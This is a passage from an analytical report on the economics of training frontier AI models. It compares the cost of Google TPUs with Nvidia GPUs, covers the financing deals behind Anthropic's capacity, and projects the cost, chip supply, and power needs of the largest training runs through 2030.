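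| Google's profit | $14,000–25,000 | 20–36% |
| Total | $70,000 | 100% |

Broadcom and Google each have to pay their chip designers out of their share. Even so, Patel and colleagues calculate that Google earns a better margin on this contract than cloud companies earn on almost all the large Nvidia contracts Patel's team has examined. Nvidia takes so much of the money in those deals that the cloud company earns only an ordinary landlord's profit.

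### What Anthropic saves

Anthropic's saving depends on which alternative its TPUs are compared with. A GB200 is slightly faster than a TPU v7 at 16 bits, so the table multiplies the GB200's hourly price by 0.92 to get the price of equal peak speed. Anthropic's rent is assumed to stay at $1.60 an hour.

| Nvidia alternative | Price for equal speed | Google keeps | Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
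| Owning GB200s, November 2025 estimate | $2.10 | $0.32 | $0.50 |
| Owning GB200s, July 2026 estimate | $1.69 | $0.57 | $0.09 |
| Renting GB200s in bulk, August 2026 | $3.04–4.60 | $0.57 | $1.44–3.00 |

By the newer estimates, Anthropic saves almost nothing compared with owning Nvidia chips, and Google keeps most of the saving. But Anthropic owns very little hardware, and in 2026 it had to rent extra capacity during a shortage. A five-year contract at $1.60 is much cheaper than those rents, and Google gives up a good deal of money by honouring it. On that comparison, much of Anthropic's advantage would come from signing before prices rose, and a long contract for Nvidia chips at 2025 prices would have had some of the same effect.

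Other customers may save less. Patel and colleagues believe $1.60 is at the low end of what Google charges, because Anthropic orders so many chips and helps Google improve them.

Buying is cheaper than renting if the chips stay useful. Ibarra and colleagues compare the TPU's performance per dollar at Google's cost and at a large outside buyer's cost. The difference implies that the buyer pays about $1.21 per chip-hour, 18% more than Google's $1.03. On the July 2026 figures, an owner paying $1.21 would keep 48 of the 66 cents saved per hour.

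Some of the saving may reach people who use Claude. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by about two-thirds when it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Patel and colleagues link the cut to cheaper computing. Competition and a more efficient model could also explain it.

### What $35 billion buys

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone put together $35 billion to supply Anthropic with more than one gigawatt of TPU capacity at Fluidstack's sites (Apollo, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt Nvidia site costs $38 billion, but the two figures cover different things, so their similarity doesn't show that TPUs save very little.

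Broadcom's quarterly report describes the deal as an agreement to buy "AI racks" and lease them to a customer for five years. TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion* adds that a company created for the purpose finances the chips and "related infrastructure". Fluidstack provides the data centre, according to Telecom Live's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic’s $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*. So the $35 billion seems to cover computing equipment and perhaps some financing costs, but not the buildings. The comparable figure for the Nvidia site is the $26 billion for its servers and network.

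On that basis, a gigawatt of TPUs looks more expensive than a gigawatt of GB200s, but a gigawatt is a poor unit for comparing them because it can power different amounts of computation. If the $35 billion pays for the 840,000 TPUs in Anthropic's two orders, which would need roughly a gigawatt, those TPUs could cost anywhere from $21 billion, the value of the orders, to the full $35 billion.

| Equipment | Cost | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent |
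|---|---|---|---|
| 478,000 GB200s | $26 billion | 1.2 million | $22,000 |
| 840,000 TPUs, if they took all the financing | $35 billion | 1.9 million | $18,000 |
| 840,000 TPUs, at the price of the orders | $21 billion | 1.9 million | $11,000 |

TPUs are cheaper in both results, by about 17% in one and 50% in the other. The results are too far apart to conclude much more, and neither Broadcom nor Apollo has published the number of chips.

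Broadcom also took on a large risk to make the sale. If Anthropic stops paying its lease, Broadcom must cover up to $29 billion, though it could take over the lease or sell the racks to reduce the loss. Its chip business earned $9.3 billion in operating income in the quarter before the deal, so $29 billion is about nine months of that business's profit. The Information says Nvidia has used similar financing to sell its own chips but has much more money to absorb a loss. Anthropic can therefore afford TPUs partly because Broadcom is willing to guarantee its lease payments, and a smaller developer couldn't count on the same terms.

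### Did the threat of TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

In November 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips without using any TPUs, because Nvidia was afraid of losing it as a customer. If this saving were a price cut, custom chips would be holding down training costs even for developers that never use them.

Most or all of the saving appears to be equity investment. Two months before the article, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, or 29% of Bernstein's $35 billion estimate for building a gigawatt of capacity. In the same month as the article, Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Patel and colleagues suggest that Nvidia prefers such investments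 to price cuts because lower prices would reduce its gross margin and frighten its shareholders.

OpenAI would still pay full price for the hardware, though, and would give Nvidia shares in return for the $10 billion. It would save only the amount by which Nvidia overpaid for those shares. If Nvidia paid 20% more than other investors would have, the saving would be about $1.7 billion per gigawatt, or 5% of the cost. The plan was also only a letter of intent, and Nvidia warned its shareholders that November that it might never lead to a final agreement.

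Easier financing can let OpenAI, which spends more than it earns, build a cluster it couldn't otherwise pay for, but it doesn't lower the cost of a chip-hour.

Nvidia's accounts show no sign of a general price cut. Its gross margin was about 75% when Patel and colleagues wrote and 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Cutting all prices by 30% would have lowered it to about 64%. A discount for one customer would be much harder to see. If OpenAI accounted for a tenth of Nvidia's sales and got 30% off, the margin would fall by less than one percentage point. Nvidia expects its margin to drop to 71–72% next. Discounts may contribute to that drop, but expensive memory is a more obvious cause.

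Nvidia has also invested in many of the smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. Patel and colleagues think these companies avoid rival chips to stay on good terms with Nvidia. That would explain why Google turned to Fluidstack and former Bitcoin miners to house its TPUs. Their reluctance also makes TPUs harder for smaller developers to rent, which helps Nvidia avoid lowering its prices.

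### The cost of keeping several kinds of chip

Using three kinds of chip gives Anthropic more suppliers and a stronger position in negotiations, but its engineers have to make the same model work properly on all of them. In September 2025 the company reported that three faults, two of them involving TPUs, had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

One fault was a configuration error on TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so an answer in English could include Thai or Chinese characters. Another was a hidden bug in Google's compiler for the TPU. A change to Anthropic's code exposed the bug, which could make the program miss the most likely next word. The last fault sent some requests to servers set up for longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

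The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made them hard to find. All three affected serving, so Anthropic could correct them without retraining any models. A similar compiler bug during training could be more expensive, because the errors would go into the model's parameters. Engineers might then have to restart from an earlier saved copy.

Moving a model to a new chip also takes time. Ibarra and colleagues report that it took hundreds of hours of engineering to prepare Google's new public software to serve Qwen3.5, the first large open-weight model it ran. A model may need only weeks of tuning if its dimensions suit the TPU's arrays, but otherwise it needs new kernels before it is competitive. Anthropic has an advantage because it employs former Google engineers who know the TPU and its compiler well.

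Whether this effort pays off depends largely on the size of the computing budget. Suppose a developer needs 500 engineers at $1 million a year each to support a second kind of chip, which does a quarter of its computing 24% more cheaply. On a budget of $40 billion a year, about Anthropic's current rate, the developer would save $2.4 billion and spend $0.5 billion on the engineers. On a budget of $1 billion, it would save only $60 million. The saving would equal the cost of the engineers at a budget of about $8.3 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on computing in the whole of 2025.

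## What do the trends imply for the next runs?

The largest run becomes more expensive when developers increase its computation faster than computation gets cheaper:

growth in run cost = growth in training computation ÷ growth in useful computation per dollar

With computation growing fivefold a year and performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold, the cost of the largest run would grow 3.4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues measured growth of only 2.4-fold a year. Over five years, costs would rise 80-fold at the lower rate and 450-fold at the higher one.

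### Why the two rates differ

If computation grew fivefold a year while cost grew only 2.4-fold, useful computation per dollar would have to double every year. Chips haven't improved that fast over any long period.

Much of the gap comes from comparing different years. The cost data end in 2023, and for much of the period they cover, the computation used to train the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's flagship chips rose 17-fold between 2016 and 2022, or 1.6-fold a year, which was faster than the long-run average. Part of that was a one-time gain from tensor cores and lower-precision number formats. Dividing 4.2 by 1.6 implies that costs grew about 2.6-fold a year, well inside the interval of 2.0 to 2.9 around the measured rate.

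The more recent rate of 1.49-fold a year leaves out the gain from shorter number formats. A developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over three years could have gained up to 26% a year from the change. With the full gain, its useful computation per dollar would have grown 1.9-fold a year, and the cost of its runs 2.7-fold.

The price trend is based on chips' peak speed, so changes in utilisation could make useful computation per dollar grow faster or slower than the trend. If developers doubled their utilisation over seven years, they gained an extra 10% a year. But the few published utilisation figures for Blackwell chips are lower than those for older chips, so utilisation may now be raising costs. Developers also pay for servers, networks and buildings, and if these get cheaper more slowly than chips do, useful computation per dollar grows less than 1.49-fold a year.

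The last source of disagreement is the price of TPUs, which Cottier and colleagues had to estimate. Without TPU-trained models, their 90% interval for cost growth runs from 2.4 to 3.7, which includes 3.4.

If computation does keep growing fivefold a year, training costs are more likely to grow 3.4-fold a year than 2.4-fold over the next few years, because developers have little room left to reduce numerical precision. Cost growth of 2.4-fold would probably require computation to grow more slowly.

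### The largest run in 2028 and 2030

Grok 4 is a reasonable starting point because Epoch AI estimated its training cost by two methods and got $490 million both times. The table projects that cost forward from the model's release in July 2025.

| Date | At 2.4-fold a year | At 3.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| July 2028 | $6.8 billion ($2–23 billion) | $19 billion ($5–70 billion) |
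| July 2030 | $39 billion ($9–160 billion) | $220 billion ($46 billion–1.1 trillion) |

The ranges combine the 90% intervals of the growth rates with a factor-of-three error in Grok 4's estimated cost, which is also treated as a 90% interval. They assume the trends continue, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The cluster's purchase price is a rough test of whether anyone could pay for these runs. On the one-gigawatt site described earlier, the yearly cost of ownership is 22% of the purchase price, so a nine-month run costs about 17% of it. A $39 billion run of that length would need a cluster costing about $230 billion. A $220 billion run would need one costing $1.3 trillion, more than the whole industry now invests in a year. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

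The higher path therefore looks possible until about 2028, when the equivalent cluster would cost around $115 billion. Reaching that path's 2030 figure would require AI to have already changed the economy a great deal.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made two well-known predictions about the cost of training. He made the first in August 2023, as Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, and the second in late 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

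| Year | Forecast of 2023 | Forecast of 2024 | Costliest known final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over $1 billion | about $1 billion, within a factor of three | about $390 million (GPT-4.5) |
| 2025 | perhaps $10 billion | a few billion | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | – | perhaps above $10 billion | $1.2–1.7 billion, if the trends held |

Most of these were too high as forecasts of the cost of a final run. The forecast of a $10 billion model in 2025 was about 20 times too high. The estimate for 2024 holds up only because Amodei allowed a factor of three in each direction. A $10 billion run in 2026 would have taken more than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months, or a fifth of OpenAI's planned budget for the year, which also has to pay for serving users.

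The forecasts are more accurate if they refer to the cost of clusters. Colossus contained over $7 billion of hardware in June 2025, and Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion. In a single answer, Amodei switched from models at a scale of $1 billion to companies' ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. Cottier and colleagues took a similar remark of his to mean amortised cost, which made the industry seem further ahead of their trend than it was.

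The growth rate in the 2024 forecast has proved more accurate than the dollar amounts. A rise from $1 billion to $10 billion in two years is 3.2-fold growth a year, close to the rate the identity gives.

Epoch AI's extrapolation from 2024 has done well so far. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that computation was growing fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so costs were roughly tripling each year. Starting from GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million, that rate predicts $560 million for July 2025, compared with $490 million for Grok 4. Starting from GPT-4's rental cost would have given $1.1 billion, about twice Grok 4's cost. The median projection for 2030 was $140 billion, which Sevilla called "a naive extrapolation". Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, said in the same article that by the mid-2030s the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than the entire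 output of the United States.

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of hardware purchases has so far proved too low. Based on a study of the largest AI supercomputers, it projected that the leading one would cost about $200 billion in 2030. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarises the trends behind the forecast: performance had grown 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips 1.6-fold. Colossus had the power of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, so 2.5-fold annual growth would have led to a system of about one million H100-equivalents by November 2026. Colossus 2 had 1.5 million by then. Epoch AI now finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

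Spending is also ahead of the pace needed to reach $200 billion in 2030. Starting from $7 billion in 2025, the cost of the leading system would have to nearly double every year, which would put it at about $15 billion in mid-2026. New Carlisle's $35 billion includes buildings, but if two-thirds of it went to computing equipment, as at the one-gigawatt site, that is still $23 billion. The cost would then have to grow only 1.7-fold a year to reach $200 billion in 2030, which is about how fast the big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing.

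### Who will pay for the next clusters?

A developer has to order data centres one to two years before it can use them, so it commits to the spending before it knows what its revenue will be. Amodei described the danger in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $10 billion at the start of that year and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing to match and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (also reported in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic therefore bought less computing than it would need if its revenue kept growing at that rate.

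Developers can borrow far more than their size would suggest if a supplier guarantees the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic had announced the plan when its annual revenue rate was below $9 billion. About $15.2 billion of the debt pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, where Google supports the rent payments. The rest is the $35 billion TPU deal described in the last section, which comes in three parts:

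| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | yes | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | yes | 5.75% |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | no | 8.5% |

B's interest rate is 2.75 percentage points higher than A2's, so Broadcom's support would save up to $660 million a year in interest on the A2 debt. This is an upper limit because part of the difference must reflect the order of repayment. The B lenders relied only on Anthropic and the resale value of the racks, which shows that some investors will lend without a guarantee.

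Epoch AI concluded in August, before the autumn fall in AI shares, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The fall matters more than it would have a year earlier, because the large cloud companies now need savings, lenders or shareholders to fund any further growth in spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that capital spending at five of them was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

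Higher interest rates alone would change little. The three-point rise in the cost of capital from the earlier example would add about 9% to the one-gigawatt site's yearly cost, which is as much as costs grow in five weeks at 2.4-fold a year. A refusal to lend would be much more serious, but it would take time to affect training. Investors have already committed money for much of the capacity due in 2027. The lenders in the TPU deal, for example, release their money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and expect to have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027. If the fall in shares slows the growth of training runs, the effect will probably appear in 2028 or later.

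### How many chips and how much power?

The supply of chips limits how much computing capacity developers can buy. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

If the largest run grows fivefold a year while world capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 0.25% of what all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 could do in a year. Five more doublings would bring the share to 8% in 2030. That is more than half the share OpenAI used for all its research, training and serving at the end of 2025, which was 10% to 15%.

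So far, the leading developers have grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold, while the world's grew about threefold. To illustrate how long that can last, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

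After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. To keep capacity growing fourfold a year while performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 every year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy. Without that speedup, capacity would grow more slowly, but developers could still train larger models each year on the chips they had accumulated.

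Power constraints point to a similar date. If training compute grows fivefold each year from Grok 4, the largest run would use 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2028 and 1.6 × 10³⁰ in July 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same extrapolation as a 3,000-fold increase by 2030. A one-gigawatt site with GB200s can do 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If chips continue to do 40% more work per watt each year, the 2028 run would need about 7 gigawatts for 90 days. The 2030 run would need 88 gigawatts for 90 days, or 29 gigawatts for nine months.

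A seven-gigawatt run is large but imaginable, since developers can spread one run over several sites. A single run drawing 29 gigawatts would use between 5% and 6% of average US electricity generation. That is also roughly the power the largest single site would have if its capacity kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts.

Amodei's figures for the industry raise the same difficulty. He put construction at 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, tripling each year to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029, which is more than half of average American electricity generation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. Amodei accepted that the tripling has to end, because the economy would grow far more slowly even if AI raised its growth rate to 10% or 20%.

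### What a price cut is worth in months

A cheaper chip reduces the cost of every run by the same proportion, but the trend continues from the lower level. Suppose runs of the planned size would reach some threshold, such as $10 billion, on a certain date. If a saving s cuts the price by that fraction, costs have to grow by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s) to reach the same threshold. At a yearly growth factor of g, that takes:

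delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

| One-time saving | Delay at 2.4-fold a year | Delay at 3.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 9.5 months | 7 months |
| 62% | 13 months | 9.5 months |
| 90% | 32 months | 23 months |

The first row is Anthropic's estimated saving from using a TPU v7 instead of a GB200 at equal utilisation. The third is Google's saving over a GB300 in the most favourable case Patel and colleagues considered. If costs keep rising from Grok 4's level, the first $10 billion run would come at the end of 2028 at the lower growth rate and at the end of 2027 at the higher one. Halving the price of computation would delay those dates to autumn 2029 and summer 2028.

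Custom chips would have a more lasting effect on costs if they improved faster each year than merchant chips. Suppose the two started level, and useful computation per dollar then grew 1.8-fold a year on custom chips and 1.49-fold on merchant chips. If the computation used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, their cost would rise 2.8-fold a year on custom chips instead of 3.4-fold. Each operation would cost half as much on custom chips after a little under four years and 61% less after five, and the gap would keep widening. To keep the cost of the largest run constant, however, useful computation per dollar would have to grow fivefold a year on either kind of chip.

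Showing that cost per operation falls faster on custom chips than on Nvidia's would require data from several generations. Each generation's comparison would use the owner's full cost per useful operation on the custom chip and on the Nvidia chip available at the same time, with the same number format and each chip's measured utilisation. If the custom chip's advantage widened over three or more generations, its cost would be falling faster. A constant advantage, however large, would save the owner money on each purchase without making costs fall faster.

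Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The partial figures don't suggest a widening lead, though they cover only two generations, which is too few to establish a trend. By Epoch AI's measure, the TPU v6e offered about six times the H100's peak performance per dollar spent on chips, while the TPU v7 offers only about twice the GB300's, or a little over three times at 8 bits.

### Why the saving goes into a bigger run

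The delay formula assumes that developers don't increase the amount of computation they plan to use when it gets cheaper. But a developer with a fixed budget has little reason to stick to the planned amount, since more computation usually produces a better model and rivals can use cheaper chips too.

The usual relation between computation and performance leads to the same conclusion without any rivals. Each doubling of computation brings roughly the same improvement, so a developer might value a run at:

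value = a × ln(budget ÷ price of computation)

Here a is a constant that expresses how much the developer would pay for improvement. One more dollar of budget adds a ÷ budget to the value, whatever the price of computation. The developer does best to keep spending until the last dollar adds just one dollar of value, which happens when the budget equals a. If the price of computation halves, the best budget stays the same, and the developer spends the whole saving on a run twice as large.

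Developers might spend more or less than this. If a better model brings in new customers, *a* grows and so does the budget. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the industry-wide result as a Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it is used more efficiently. The cost per unit of computing is falling, but usage is growing faster, so total spending rises.

The same logarithmic returns can also be a reason to spend money on things other than the largest run. Amodei gave the example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it on training. Raising training's share to 70% would cost $20 billion and make the training effort 1.4 times as large, which is less than half a doubling on a logarithmic scale. He thought the company might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also said that a company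 chooses its total computing a year or more ahead, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. If so, a chip that turns out cheaper to run than expected frees capacity for experiments, training or customers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that developers don't always choose the bigger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if OpenAI had continued the roughly hundredfold increase between earlier generations, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as the $1.6 billion run in the first section's worked example. Instead, OpenAI used less training computation than for GPT-4.5 and focused on further training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to be a larger run again. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on computing kept rising.

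### Better algorithms make old capabilities cheap

Researchers also reach the same capability with less computation by improving the model's design, the training method or the data. This is called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. It has probably lowered the cost of a given capability faster than better chips have.

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar rates from an older Epoch AI estimate and a guess by Amodei of about fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models in Meta's Llama families and gets central estimates of four- to eightfold, with intervals running from no progress to tenfold. At the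 high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least computation that any model has needed to reach each level of capability falls.

The most recent review of this evidence is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. In it, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and warns that the number might change from day to day. Few developers disclose how much computation they use for training, so many of the estimates rest on a handful of models. Most estimates also leave out improvements in the later phases of training, such as reinforcement learning.

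Experiments give a lower figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much computation small models need when trained with old and new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold, which works out at 2.23-fold a year over the whole period. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments don't count gains from better data, so the true rate could easily be higher.

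These rates greatly affect the cost of catching up. Suppose a developer matched Grok 4 a year after its release, using chips that give 1.49 times as much computation per dollar. If algorithms improved 2.23-fold in that year, the developer would pay about $150 million instead of $490 million. If they improved tenfold, it would pay about $33 million. Halving chip prices would cut the cost by the same amount as ten months of algorithmic progress at the slower rate, or less than four months at the faster one.

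Better algorithms, like cheaper chips, let a developer get more from a given budget, so they give it no reason to spend less on its largest run. Some new methods may also help most at large scale, as the transformer did, in which case a developer has to keep increasing computation to get the full benefit. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, can take much less computation, but someone has to train the larger model first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training computation.

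Algorithmic progress could still slow the growth of the largest runs by limiting how long they last. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, contributing to the fivefold growth in computation. A developer that starts a run early gets more training time but must use older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous yearly rate r, a run of L years that must finish on a fixed date provides effective computation proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is highest when L = 1 ÷ r. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, r is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. With tenfold algorithmic progress, the best length falls to 4.6 months.

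Epoch AI expected runs to reach the longer limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4.5 probably took three to five and a half months, so if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the longest runs may already be at the limit. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep computation growing fivefold a year. If they didn't, computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year and, with chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would grow 2.4-fold a year.
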